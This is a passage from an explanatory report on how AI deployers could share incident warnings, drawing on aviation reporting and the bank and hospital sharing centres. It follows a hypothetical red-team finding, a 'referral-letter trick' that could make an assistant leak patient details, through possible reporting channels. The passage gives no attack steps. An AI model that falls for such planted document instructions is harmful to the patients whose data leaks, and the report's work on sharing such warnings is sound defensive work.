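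Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other there. The data showed the danger before the crash, but nobody had removed the risky helicopter route.

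AI developers release models every few months, while an aircraft type may fly for decades. Anyone analysing pooled AI reports would therefore have less time to find a pattern before the model changed. Aviation also had regulators who could require every airline to make a repair. McGregor wants the AI industry to adopt aviation's "blameless" culture, but NASA's scheme gave pilots a written promise limiting punishment, and no one has offered deployers a comparable promise for reporting AI flaws.

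### Why banks share warnings

American banks set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to exchange warnings about attacks. Thousands of financial firms around the world now belong to it. Hospitals have a similar centre, Health-ISAC.

Members can submit reports anonymously. They also label each message with a colour that sets who may see it. Only the recipients may read a red message, but they may pass a green one on within their community. Fees depend on a firm's size. In 2014, US regulators recommended that institutions of every size take part, which helped banks' security staff reassure lawyers who were nervous about taking part.

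Banks also have a commercial reason to share warnings. The same criminals often attack one bank after another, so a bank that shares a warning today may receive one next week. From 2011 to 2013, attackers repeatedly overloaded the websites of dozens of American financial companies. Banks exchanged technical details through FS-ISAC during the attacks, and those attacked later could prepare. Most accounts of how much this helped come from people who took part. There is no good estimate of how many attacks FS-ISAC has prevented, partly because a bank that blocks an attack cannot know what it would have lost.

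Participation in a sharing scheme can fall quickly. CISA runs a free feed that automatically passes technical signs of attacks between computers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of signs shared fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal contributor had stopped. A body that publishes only its membership could hide a similar fall, which is a good reason to ask the Frontier Model Forum and MITRE how many useful reports they handle.

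*AI incident sharing best practices from other fields*, a post on an online forum, suggests creating a centre for AI deployers or adding a branch to the existing centre for the technology industry. A new centre could group its members by the model they use, so that a hospital and a bank on the same model would receive the same warnings. The existing centres already have members, staff and trust, but they divide companies by industry, and companies in different industries can share a foundation model.

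### Where the hospital group's warning goes

Suppose the hospital group's red team finds the referral-letter trick and wants the bank to know about it. What happens next depends on whether the flaw has harmed anyone.

| Channel | If only the red team has seen the flaw | If it has leaked a real patient's details |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | A repair protects the bank, but the developer may not explain it | The same, though probably faster |
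| Frontier Model Forum | Rival developers may hear of it, but the bank will not | The same |
| MITRE | A public case study is possible in ATLAS | The bank may also see an anonymised report, if it is a member |
| AI Incident Database | At most an "issue" | An incident, if the leak becomes public |
| OECD monitor | Nothing, unless the press covers it | An entry, if the press covers it |
| AI Vulnerability Database | The bank can find a public entry, if it looks | The same |
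| EU and Californian reporting | No report | Probably no report for this product |
| US coordination group | Outside its purpose | Outside its purpose, unless ordinary software is at fault |
| Health-ISAC, then FS-ISAC | The bank may receive a warning | The same |

FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting flaws to several places at once, could save the hospital group from filling in many separate forms. It would not require any recipient to pass the report on to the bank.

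If a patient's letter actually leaked, American health privacy law would normally also require the hospital group to tell the patient and the federal health department. The department publishes details only of breaches that affect at least 500 people, so a leak of one letter would not appear. The public entry for a large breach gives the hospital's name and the number of patients, but it does not have to mention a model.

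The route through the two industry centres looks most promising for a security flaw. Health-ISAC and FS-ISAC both know how to handle sensitive warnings, and sector centres can exchange them through a national council. FS-ISAC was also one of MITRE's partners in the 2024 project, so it has some experience with AI incidents. The hospital group's warning would be more likely to reach banks if it described an attack method that works on any assistant reading outside documents. If the warning described a fault in discharge letters, someone at Health-ISAC might reasonably conclude that banks had no use for it.

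This route still needs four things to happen. The hospital group has to write the report, Health-ISAC has to pass it on, FS-ISAC has to send it to members, and someone at the bank has to recognise that it applies to the bank's assistant. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success and the steps were independent, the warning would get through only 24 per cent of the time:

0.7⁴ = 0.24

A second route with the same chances, perhaps through MITRE, would raise this to about 40 per cent. It would not double the chance, because both routes need the hospital group to write the report. More routes could never raise the bank's chance of hearing above 70 per cent unless the hospital group became more willing to report.
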